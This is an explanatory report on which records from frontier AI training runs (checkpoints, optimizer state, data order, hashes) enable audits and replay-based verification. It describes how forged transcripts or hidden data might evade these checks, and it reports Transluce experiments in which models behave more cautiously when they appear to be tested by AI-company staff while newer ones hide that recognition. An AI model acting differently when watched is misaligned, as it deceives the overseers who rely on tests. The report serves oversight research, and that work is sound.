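# Retention of checkpoints, data logs and configurations from frontier AI training runs

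## What a training run leaves behind and what an audit needs

A training run is a computation that adjusts the billions of numbers in a large AI model over weeks or months, until the model predicts text well and behaves roughly as its developer wants. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes the software the Chinese company ByteDance uses to save its runs, gives an idea of the scale. One recent model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and some runs use as many as 12,288 processors at once. A run leaves behind saved copies of the half-trained model, lists of data, settings files and logs. Developers make most of these records for engineering reasons, and common training software deletes older copies of the model as it goes. Retention concerns which records survive, and a record's retention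 period is how long a developer must keep it or says it will.

The records matter because outsiders have begun to audit the companies that build the most capable models. Most outside testing examines the finished model, but a trajectory audit examines how a model changed during training and why, so it also needs records of the run. Those records are hard to recreate later. If no one saved a checkpoint in the third week, the developer can recover it only by repeating the first three weeks of training, and only if it still has the right data, settings and code.

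### One step of training

Training repeats one small operation a great many times. Suppose a toy model has a single adjustable number, or weight, which it multiplies by the input to get its prediction. If the weight is 0.5 and the first training example has input 1 and correct output 1, the model predicts 0.5, which is 0.5 too low. The training algorithm then computes a gradient, which measures how the error changes with the weight, and moves the weight in the opposite direction. Here the gradient is −0.5, so the weight goes up. The usual algorithms for large models also keep a running total of recent gradients. If that total is −0.2, the algorithm shrinks it by a tenth to −0.18, adds the new gradient to get −0.68, and raises the weight by a tenth of 0.68, to 0.568.

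The memory is the optimizer state, the running statistics that the algorithm keeps for each weight and uses to compute the next update. If someone had saved only the weight and resumed from 0.5 with the memory at zero, the same example would have moved the weight to 0.55. The model would still learn, but its weights would take different values from those in the original run.

Data order, the exact sequence in which the model trains on its examples, matters for a similar reason. Suppose there is a second example with the input 2 and the correct output 0. If the model trains on the first example and then the second, the weight ends at 0.402. In the opposite order, from the same starting point, it ends at about 0.222.

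The random seed, the configuration and the code version also determine the result. The seed is the number from which a computer generates its apparently random choices, such as the starting weights or the shuffling of the data, and the same seed gives the same choices. The configuration is the list of settings, which in the toy case includes the two tenths. The code version identifies the exact programs that did the arithmetic.

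A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, with or without the rest of what the run needs to continue. Full training state is everything needed to resume exactly: weights, optimizer state, random-number state, position in the data, configuration and code version. Wan and colleagues report that their system saves the weights and the optimizer's statistics from the graphics processors. From the ordinary processors it saves the random-number state, the step count, the schedule for the size of the updates, and the state of the data loader, including text that the loader has read but not yet fed to the model. Even this buffered text matters for exact resumption. With full training state and the data, one can replay a stretch of training by re-running it from one saved state and checking that it arrives at the next. A training transcript consists of the settings, data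 sequence and series of checkpoints that make replay possible.

### From raw text to released model

Data preparation comes first. Developers gather text from the web, books, code and other sources, filter it, remove duplicates and convert it into tokens. This stage produces the raw files, the filtering programs, several intermediate versions and the final files. Careful developers also produce a dataset manifest, which lists every file or example with its source and its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data, which changes if the data changes). Once the final files exist, the intermediate versions and the text that the filters removed have little engineering use, so both are natural candidates for deletion.

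In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across all of that data. The software writes logs (the error at each step, the speed of the machines, scores on periodic tests) and, at intervals, saves checkpoints. Checkpoints exist mainly because processors fail, and a run without a recent save would have to start over. Over six months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted how often the software had to reshape a checkpoint for a different arrangement of processors. It did so 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to pass a model on to the next stage and 19,844 times for evaluation. Developers evidently return to intermediate models often while a project is active.

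Some public training tools delete older checkpoints by default. According to AMD's *Checkpoint management*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software, the open-source program TorchTitan has saving switched off by default. Once an engineer switches it on, the program saves every 500 steps and keeps only the ten latest checkpoints, a window of about 5,000 steps. The checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) run to step 1,413,814 in the first of three pretraining stages. In a stage of that length, ten saves would cover roughly the last third of one per cent. The settings in ServiceNow's *TrainingCheckpointConfig* keep five saves and delete the oldest first, although an engineer can exempt every *n*th save. The program in Hugging Face's *Trainer features* keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a limit. These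 defaults do not establish what any frontier developer does with its own software.

Some checkpoints are also less complete than they look. Users of AMD's software can leave out the optimizer state or the random-number state with a single setting, and Hugging Face warns that without the optimizer's file the optimizer "restarts from scratch" when training resumes. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* states that when a team sends checkpoints to remote object storage, the weights and optimizer data go there, but the random-number and data-loader state stay on the training environment's local file system. An archive that holds only the remote copy therefore lacks the state that determines which data the model would have seen next.

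The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a far smaller collection of example prompts with good answers. It leaves the examples, the instructions given to the people or models that wrote them, and another set of checkpoints. Hugging Face's program has an option to keep only the checkpoint with the best score. That is enough for someone who just wants a good model, but it leaves an auditor no other checkpoint from this stage for comparison. Around this stage the developer also begins training the model to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. A checkpoint saved before then, called a pre-safety-training checkpoint, lets an auditor measure what safety training changed, but it would be dangerous if someone malicious obtained it.

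In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program or a second model rates each attempt, and the algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This involves new kinds of records: the attempts, the scores, the scoring rules and the software environments in which the model acted. When the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, the record of its reasoning, actions and tool results in one episode or test is called an agent transcript. None of the checkpoint contents that Wan and colleagues list would preserve what the model wrote or how it scored. A developer can therefore keep the full training state for every hour of reinforcement learning and still be unable to read what happened, unless it separately kept the attempts.

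Releasing a model leaves behind the final weights, the instructions and filters that surround the model in the product, and published documents such as a model card, which summarizes what the model is and how it performed in tests. In AMD's guide, TorchTitan by default writes only the weights at the last save, which is enough to run the model but not to continue its training exactly.

### Three levels of record

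Written documentation is the cheapest level of retention. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, draws on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a developer a point for a clear and complete description of every stage that substantively changes the model. Such descriptions provide a useful overview but little detail. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) compares the model card of SmolLM3, an open language model, with its configuration files. The card gives broad categories such as web, code and mathematics, while the files list individual portions of the data by language, including separate sets for Python, Java and Rust. Neither an outside reader nor a developer who had lost the files could recover that detail from the card.

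The next level is logs and hashes, which record what happened step by step and allow a later reader to detect changes. In an example from the study, somebody modified the dataset published for reproducing one version of Olmo 3 after that version had been trained, replacing some redacted documents with a placeholder, which affects exact reproduction. Only a hash from the time of the run can show whether the stored data are the data used in training. Some researchers already use hashes this way with open models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) ties each checkpoint it uses, from base model through fine-tuning to final release, to the hash of a particular snapshot.

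A hash has two limits as evidence. First, it shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, so a developer who holds both can replace both. Keeping a copy of the hash outside the developer's control solves this, as does write-once storage, in which nobody can change or delete a record for a set period. Second, a hash cannot show that an authentic file is the right one or that it is complete. For example, a manifest's hash will not reveal that its compiler left out a dataset.

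Replayable state is the most demanding level, and it addresses that second limit. If an auditor re-runs a stretch of training with the listed data and reproduces the next checkpoint, the list is very probably correct for that stretch. Replay needs nearly everything in the table, so losing one small file can prevent it.

| Record | Inspect | Compare over time | Replay | Prove it is unaltered | Lost if missing |
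|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards, reports, design notes | Yes | Between releases | No | With an outside hash | The developer's reasons and its own account of the stages |
| Configuration and code version | Yes | Yes, including changes during the run | Required | With an outside hash | Which settings applied at which step |
| Dataset manifest | Sources and counts | Between data versions | Identifies the right files | With an outside hash | Any check that today's data match the run's data |
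| Training examples | Yes, by search | Between stages | Required | Against the manifest | Which text could have taught a behaviour |
| Data order | Yes | Links each checkpoint to the data before it | Required | With an outside hash | What the model saw just before it changed |
| Logs of error and test scores | Yes | Yes, step by step | Gives values to match | With an outside hash or write-once storage | Sudden jumps, restarts and interventions |
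| Weights-only checkpoints | Yes, by running any test | Yes | A target, but not an exact starting point | With an outside hash | The model's behaviour at earlier points |
| Optimizer state | Little to read | Little use alone | Required | With an outside hash | Exact continuation from a checkpoint |
| Random-number state | Nothing to read | No | Required | With an outside hash | The same shuffles and sampled answers |
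| Scoring rules and scores from reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Required for that stage | With an outside hash or write-once storage | What the training encouraged |
| Model attempts and agent transcripts | Yes, by reading or search | Yes | A check on regenerated attempts | With an outside hash or write-once storage | What the model did to earn its scores |
| Hashes | No | Show that a file changed | Confirm that the inputs are the right ones | Only if an outsider holds them | Proof for every other row |

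### A question that only history answers

For many purposes the finished model is enough. An auditor checking whether a system can write working attack code, for example, does not need to know when it learned to do so. But tests of the finished model can give a misleading picture of how it normally behaves, because the model may recognise a test and act differently. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes experiments by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says newer ones no longer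 do.

Testing a finished model also cannot establish when a behaviour appeared or after which data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company used training records to investigate its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Usage data linked the habit to the optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, but did not explain it. Staff then compared reinforcement learning attempts that contained the words with attempts at the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the versions with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Staff also tracked how often the words occurred during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that the two rates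 rose in nearly the same proportion. Finally, they found many examples containing goblins in the supervised fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5, which suggested a loop in which one stage rewarded the habit and another taught it again.

The investigation used attempts, scores, fine-tuning examples and mention rates over the course of training. It needed no replay, and OpenAI says it led the company to remove the reward signal and filter the data. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" a spread from one condition to the other, which seems the right strength because the comparisons are correlational. OpenAI was also investigating itself, and an outside auditor would have needed the same records. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause.

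Checkpoints also let auditors run new tests on old models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints saved every few steps during 40-step runs that fine-tuned models to write insecure code. This narrow task sometimes produces emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour well outside the task. In five of the seven runs where that happened, an earlier checkpoint had reached at least 90% of the final skill with no sign of the wider misbehaviour. Someone with only the last checkpoint would have concluded that the skill and the misbehaviour appeared together. These were very short fine-tuning runs on models that had already been pretrained, so the same separation may not hold over months of pretraining.

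The spacing of saved checkpoints limits how precisely an auditor can date a change in a model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which abilities emerge, uses models selected partly for their dense published checkpoints and samples about 20 from the first trillion tokens of each model's training. A change between two sampled checkpoints can be dated only to that interval. Even one earlier checkpoint helps, however. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), on verifying that a developer has made a model forget particular data, distinguishes an evaluator who sees only the released model from an authorised auditor who also holds the version before deletion. Only the auditor can measure the change for each individual record.

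Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to a million documents is as useless as access to none and that auditors primarily need access to people. The goblin case partly supports his view, since staff who knew the reward signals knew where to look. But people leave, and they forget which run used which data. Auditors are better off with access to both staff and records, though only the records are subject to deletion settings.

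### What *Frontier AI Auditing* would have developers provide

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for outside audits. A large group from research institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published it in January. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It defines an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It describes four AI Assurance Levels, each with more access than the one below.

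Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the first, auditors query several checkpoints or variants of a model from outside and take the company's attestations about its training processes largely at face value. This takes a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 by their estimate. The second level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. It adds samples of training and testing logs, subsets of the training data and records of how the company allocated its computing power. At the third, auditors work with the company for years and review major training runs as they happen. They have full access to all models, the training data and detailed logs backed by cryptographic evidence of their origin, such as "proof of training". The fourth adds tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first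 level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might be ready by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

The proposal covers parts of the training history. An appendix of possible forms of access includes "checkpoint histories", training procedures, hyperparameters (the numerical settings of a run) and training-run records. Neither this appendix nor the summary of the four levels mentions optimizer state, data order or a retention period. The "multiple checkpoints" in the first level could be successive points in one run or several versions of a product, and only successive points would help a trajectory audit.

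This emphasis reflects the authors' main concern, which is that a company could conceal a large run or an unaudited model. They discuss proof of training mostly as a way to account for all of a company's computing power. An auditor could account for every processor-hour and still have no way to find out which data preceded a change in the model's behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors, like financial auditors, should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This rule works for records that exist. But if the training software deleted a checkpoint on schedule, months before any auditor asked for it, the company has not refused access, and an adverse inference would be justified only if the company was already expected to keep the file.

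## Training transcripts that let a verifier re-run part of a run

The most exact list of files for developers to keep comes from research on how a developer can prove to a sceptical outsider that a particular training run produced a particular model. This is a narrower problem than auditing. Researchers first studied it to settle disputes about who owns a model, and later adapted the answer for governments that want to check what companies, or other governments, are training.

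### Proof-of-Learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning in 2021. If two companies both claim to have trained the same model, both may hold the final weights, since one could have copied them, but only the company that did the training has the history of the run. In Shavit's (2023) description of the method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, that company keeps the training transcript, with a checkpoint (including optimizer state) every *k* steps.

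The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. It then picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and replays the *k* steps from the earlier to the later one. It accepts a segment if ‖W − W′‖, the distance between the recorded later checkpoint W and the replayed checkpoint W′, is less than a small tolerance ε.

In the toy model with a single weight, the transcript starts with a weight of 0.5 and a memory of −0.2, lists two examples, and gives 0.402 as the next checkpoint. A verifier who repeats the two steps also gets 0.402. If the transcript listed the examples in the wrong order, the replay would end at 0.222 and the verifier would reject it. A replay that starts with the memory at zero ends at 0.375, so an honest trainer who had lost the memory value would fail too, and the verifier could not tell from this check whether a record was missing or false.

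### What Shavit adds

Shavit asks whether a government could detect that someone had used many AI chips to train a model in breach of a rule, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain data. This is harder than settling an ownership dispute because the developer might not admit that the run took place. The developer also knows the run's true history and might be willing to spend more than the run cost on faking a different one.

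1. Software built into each AI chip interrupts it at random moments and copies the model weights in its memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy is only a slice of the model. The chip computes a hash of the slice. The slice itself goes into the developer's storage, and the hash stays in a part of the chip that the developer cannot write to, or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
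2. The developer saves a training transcript for each run and gives the verifier hashes of it.
3. The verifier keeps a register of who owns which chips, picks some at random and inspects them. Inspectors check the serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript of the run that led to that slice.
5. The developer loads the full transcript into a trusted cluster, a group of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Programs there check the transcript against the hashes, replay chosen segments and test whether the run followed the rules. Only the results leave the cluster.

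The developer therefore keeps everything bulky or secret, and the verifier holds only hashes and the register. Snapshots are taken at random times because a developer who knew when one was coming could put other weights in memory just before it. A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one.

The verifier can inspect a random sample of chips. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days, so a chip in constant use has a 95% chance of recording at least one in 30 days. If a developer owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would occupy 314 of them for a year. Each random inspection would then have about a 0.3% chance of finding a chip with evidence of the run (314 in 100,000, times 95%), and the verifier would need 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of finding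 at least one. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which used about one-thirtieth of the computation, it would need roughly 24,300 inspections.

Under this scheme, the developer has to keep transcripts even for small runs, because without a transcript nobody can tell whether a slice came from a small run or from an early point in a large one. The developer also has to keep each transcript until the verifier has inspected it, so the inspection schedule sets the retention period.

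Shavit presents this as a design with open problems and did not build it. Chips already sold may lack the necessary security features, and the chip's software has no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling. An auditor invited by the developer may not need the chip snapshots, since nobody disputes that the run took place. The transcript and the replay are the useful parts for a trajectory audit.

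### Tying the transcript to the data

Replaying part of a training run takes as much compute as the original training did, so a verifier can practically re-run only a few segments. Different training histories might also lead to the same final weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a remedy for each problem.

To rule out alternative histories, they take the choice of data order away from the developer. The developer hashes every training example, joins the hashes together with a random number *r* of its own, and hashes the result to get a seed:

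s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples and ∘ means joining end to end. A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the data order. If the developer later changes even a comma in one document, the seed changes and the program gives an unrelated order, which will not fit the checkpoints. The random number *r* lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The developer also has less to store, because anyone with the list of hashes and *r* can recompute the order.

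The verifier still needs evidence that the model trained in that order, and Choi and colleagues get it from a side effect of training. A language model fits examples it has just seen better than similar text it has never seen, then partly forgets them. They measure this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts a text worse. An example's memorisation score is the average loss on held-out text (text that the developer kept out of training) minus the loss on the example. If both losses are 3.0 at one checkpoint, the score is zero. If the loss at the next checkpoint is 2.9 on held-out text and 2.7 on the example, the score has risen to 0.2. The verifier should see a rise like this if the model trained on the example between the two checkpoints.

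The same scores give an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the score that a tenth of held-out texts fall below. If the model trained on everything in a segment, very few of the segment's examples should fall below that score. If it skipped half of them, the skipped half should behave like held-out text, so a tenth of that half, or 5% of the whole segment, should fall below it. The largest fraction the developer could have skipped is therefore ten times the share of examples that fall below that score.

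Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text over 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had published the exact data order. On average, memorisation of each stretch of data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when updates are smaller.

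They then simulated dishonest developers. In one experiment, the model skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data claimed for a segment, and checking 1% of the examples was enough to distinguish even the 5% case from honest training. In another, they added undeclared data to a single segment, either 50% more web text or 5% more programming code. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, because a verifier cannot test examples that the developer has not disclosed. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it revealed the added data.

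The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original run, not counting any replay. The verifier calculates four sets of losses, each on 1% of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training update (4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%).

### Forged transcripts

Shavit cites two papers whose forged transcripts passed the original Proof-of-Learning procedure, an early version of these checks. Choi and colleagues report that their combined tests catch all the attacks on Proof-of-Learning that had been published when they wrote, but they describe the tests as heuristics, not proofs, so a new kind of forgery might defeat them.

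They also acknowledge that the tests would probably miss a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few segments, so the tests cannot rule out a single copyrighted book or a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Small direct edits to the weights would also escape detection. The tests do not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes and nobody can fix the order in advance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adds that models may not always memorise recent data in the way the tests assume.

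Re-running a segment of training would probably expose a manifest that left out a whole dataset, provided that the model trained on that dataset during the segment. It would be less likely to expose the omission of a few hundred poisoned documents spread over months of training, though a trajectory audit might well be looking for such documents.

### Why a replay does not match exactly

So far the replay has only had to come close to the recorded checkpoint, because computers round their results and so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then loses the second 0.4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

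A graphics processor splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Processor types differ in the number and size of their computing units and in how long they take to fetch data from memory, so they add the pieces in different orders and get slightly different results. These differences accumulate over a run. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia processor, using the same software, seed and data order and switching on the options that force repeatable arithmetic. Repeated runs on one type were identical, but runs on different types ended with different weights.

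This makes the tolerance difficult to set. The verifier rejects honest developers if ε is too small and can accept forgeries if ε is too large. Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by making the two machines agree exactly. The trainer calculates in higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each operation, which usually removes any disagreement between processors.

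Two machines can still round a value differently when it is close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer's machine calculates 0.2501 and the auditor's 0.2499, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.3 and 0.2. The trainer therefore keeps a log that records "up", "down" or "ignore" for each value, and the auditor follows the trainer's choice for values close to a boundary. With this log, Srivastava and colleagues got exactly the same weights on every pairing of the three processor types. They tested ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2 with 117 million, which they fine-tuned on a small collection of Shakespeare instead of training it from scratch.

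After compression, the log took 91 to 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 for GPT-2. Saving GPT-2's weights would have taken 2.78 gigabytes per step, about 140 times as much. With the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The 140-fold saving depends on the steps being small. Each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, and the log grows with the number of tokens processed. At the same rate, the 8.8 billion tokens in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would need roughly 300 terabytes of rounding logs, for a model whose weights fit in half a gigabyte. Most of that log would be unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting. For large runs, replaying on the same type of processor looks more practical, which requires the developer to record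 the processor type.

### Merkle trees

Exact replay lets a verifier compare checkpoints by their hashes alone. Srivastava and colleagues store the hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. With eight checkpoints, the trainer hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four, then repeats this to get two and finally one, called the root. A change to any checkpoint changes every hash above it, including the root, so a trainer who publishes the 32-byte root is committed to all eight files. To show later that a certain file was among them, the trainer hands over the file and the three other hashes needed to recompute the root. With a million files, the trainer would need to hand over twenty hashes.

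The tree also helps locate a disagreement. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, a client who distrusts a trained model hires an auditor to repeat the run and build a second tree. If the two roots match, so does every checkpoint. If they differ, the two sides compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs, and continue until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. This takes three rounds for eight checkpoints and ten for a thousand. A judge then has to re-run only the interval before that checkpoint. But the auditor must repeat the entire run, which no outsider could afford for a frontier model, so at that scale a verifier would have to combine the tree with sampling of segments.

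### Keeping only the segments drawn for checking

Once a trainer has committed to a set of checkpoints, a verifier can choose some at random and let the trainer delete the others. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientists built on this idea. The scientist posts the full specification of a run to a public ledger that nobody can alter. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), the scientist hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the root. After that, a random number determines which segments the verifier will replay. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, which cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the paper's tests.

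If a share *s* of the run never took place and the verifier replays *k* random segments, the run passes with a probability of at most (1 − s)ᵏ. With ten segments, this limit is 35% when a tenth of the run is missing and 0.1% when half is. Nguyen and colleagues measured pass rates of 31% to 49% in the first case, depending on the type of model, and no passes in the second. For a 95% chance of catching a run with a tenth missing, the verifier needs 29 segments. In their runs, the chance of catching a change confined to one segment was only 1.5% to 12%.

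Researchers also tested whether statistics that the scientist reports about each step, such as the size of the updates, could replace the replay. The statistics exposed some kinds of tampering, but they detected partly invented runs little better than chance, because the reported numbers resembled those of real training. Training logs are useful for finding where something changed, but logs that only the developer has written and kept are weak evidence that the training happened.

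The models in these tests had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues did not implement the ledger or test forgers who adapt to the check. For their image classifier, the tolerance they derived from honest replays to allow for rounding ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the distance the weights moved during a segment. At the upper end, a replay could miss by most of that distance and still pass.

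Deleting checkpoints to save storage is a serious drawback for a trajectory audit. The deleted checkpoints are no longer needed to check whether the developer was honest, but an auditor may want to know a year later when a model began to deceive its users. That auditor has to choose checkpoints based on what the investigation finds, and the ones near the change will probably be gone. A hash in the Merkle tree proves that such a checkpoint existed, but the checkpoint can't be recovered from it.

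### Checking without seeing the secrets

Replay also needs a place where someone can run the developer's code on its data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss partial re-running in a data centre that both sides trust. They call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" and consider the need for access to code a major downside, since a government may guard its AI code and weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The problem is milder in a domestic audit, where a contract and the law can bind the auditor. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the mechanisms they cover to need years of research before use, and list trusted data centres among those where work has to start early.

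Cryptography might remove the need for a trusted place. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could in principle prove that it had trained a model as claimed without showing the data or the weights. Existing systems are far too slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite one that needs 22 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, compared with six seconds for their own method.

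*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes making such proofs practical by proving only a random sample of the calculations. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the chips publish Merkle roots of intermediate results at every step, and devices installed by the auditor hash the network traffic between machines. These hashes are a record that the developer did not make, so the developer cannot simply invent a run. When the auditor asks about a step, the developer repeats it and proves that randomly chosen values agree with what it published. If 1% of the values are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

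The developer would store the weights from each of the latest 100 steps, which comes to 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. To let the auditor ask about any step in the run, the developer would have to keep either the weights from every step or regular checkpoints and everything needed for an exact replay. For such a replay, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the state of the optimizer, the data loader and every random component, the schedule of seeds, the numerical precision, the low-level routines that did the arithmetic, and the order in which the machines combined their results. None of the other proposals specifies the computing environment in such detail.

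Nobody has tested the proposal at this scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. Most of that cost comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, which they estimate at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors. Some ways of dividing a model among processors would cost much more until someone writes new software for them. The team lists thirteen open problems and considers the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters for each token.

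### The minimum record set

All of these proposals need much the same records, though they differ in which ones a developer can replace with something smaller.

| Record | Use in verification | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Check that the run began from random numbers | The seed and the program that generates them |
| Full training state at regular intervals | Start a replay and compare its result | Fewer checkpoints, if an exact replay can rebuild those in between |
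| Training data as the model received them, and some held-out text | Supply the replay and the memorisation test | None, since a hash can identify the data but not restore them |
| Data order | Give the model the right examples at each step | Hashes of the examples and a seed, if the developer fixed the order that way |
| Configuration, including any changes during the run, and code version | Repeat the same calculation | None |
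| Processor type, software libraries, precision and division of work among machines | Reproduce the rounding, or set a fair tolerance | Rounding logs, if the auditor uses other processors |
| Hashes or a Merkle root, in outside hands since the run | Show that the files are the originals | None, since a hash made afterwards proves much less |

Most of these files are small, except for the checkpoints and the data. The cost of storing and replaying those depends heavily on the size of the model and the interval between saves. Choi and colleagues' check on data order needs at least two checkpoints per pass through the data. TorchTitan's window of ten checkpoints would leave only nine replayable intervals.

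Seeds and dataset hashes fixed before training are not enough to replay reinforcement learning, because they cannot replace the model's attempts and their scores. A developer that wants a verifier to be able to re-run this stage has to save the attempts and scores as the run produces them.

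## Pythia and OLMo, open runs that published checkpoints and data order

A few research groups already publish much of what the verification proposals ask developers to keep. One group made the Pythia models, which Choi and colleagues tested, and another made the OLMo models. Both released checkpoints from throughout pretraining, along with the data and its order.

### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 language models that the research group EleutherAI made to study training itself. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates.

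Each Pythia run lasted 143,000 steps. At every step the model processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a run covered about 300 billion tokens. The team saved the starting weights, a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and ten early checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 steps, for a total of 154 per model.

For each version of the Pile, all eight Pythia models trained on the same batches in the same order. The team published the tokenized files and a script that rebuilds the data loader, so anyone can read any batch. EleutherAI recommends downloading these files instead of retokenizing the Pile, to preserve the order. A model trains on 1,024,000 sequences between two regular checkpoints, and a researcher who notices a change in that interval can list all of those sequences.

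Biderman and colleagues needed nearly all of these records to test how far the pronouns in the training data cause gender bias. For four model sizes, they resumed training from a checkpoint and its optimizer state saved 21 billion tokens before the end of the run, with 7% of training left. They used the same data in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On a benchmark that tests which pronoun a model matches with an occupation, every retrained model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than the original, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to going against it.

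Only the pronouns differed in this experiment. Comparing models trained on different datasets would not have isolated their effect, because the datasets would differ in many ways, and even the data order may affect measured bias. The benchmarks are a weaker part of the evidence, since their designers did not intend them for this kind of model. An auditor could use the same method to test whether certain documents caused a behaviour, by resuming from a checkpoint before the model saw them and leaving them out. The cost depends on how early the documents appeared, and repeating even the last 7% of a frontier model's training would be expensive.

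Other findings needed only the weights and the data order. Biderman and colleagues counted how often the terms in a set of test questions had appeared in the training data up to each checkpoint. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with those counts after about step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training. Earlier checkpoints and smaller models showed little correlation.

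Optimizer state has been harder to obtain. EleutherAI says in one version of its instructions that it has the complete checkpoints but does not serve them at scale, because the optimizer states are large and it expected less demand for them. Pythia Paths, an unsigned 2026 review of the released files, found that many of the optimizer files are now public and that the samples it examined include random-number state. But names and coverage are inconsistent, and the review treats exact continuation of training as unproven until someone replays a single step and gets the same result.

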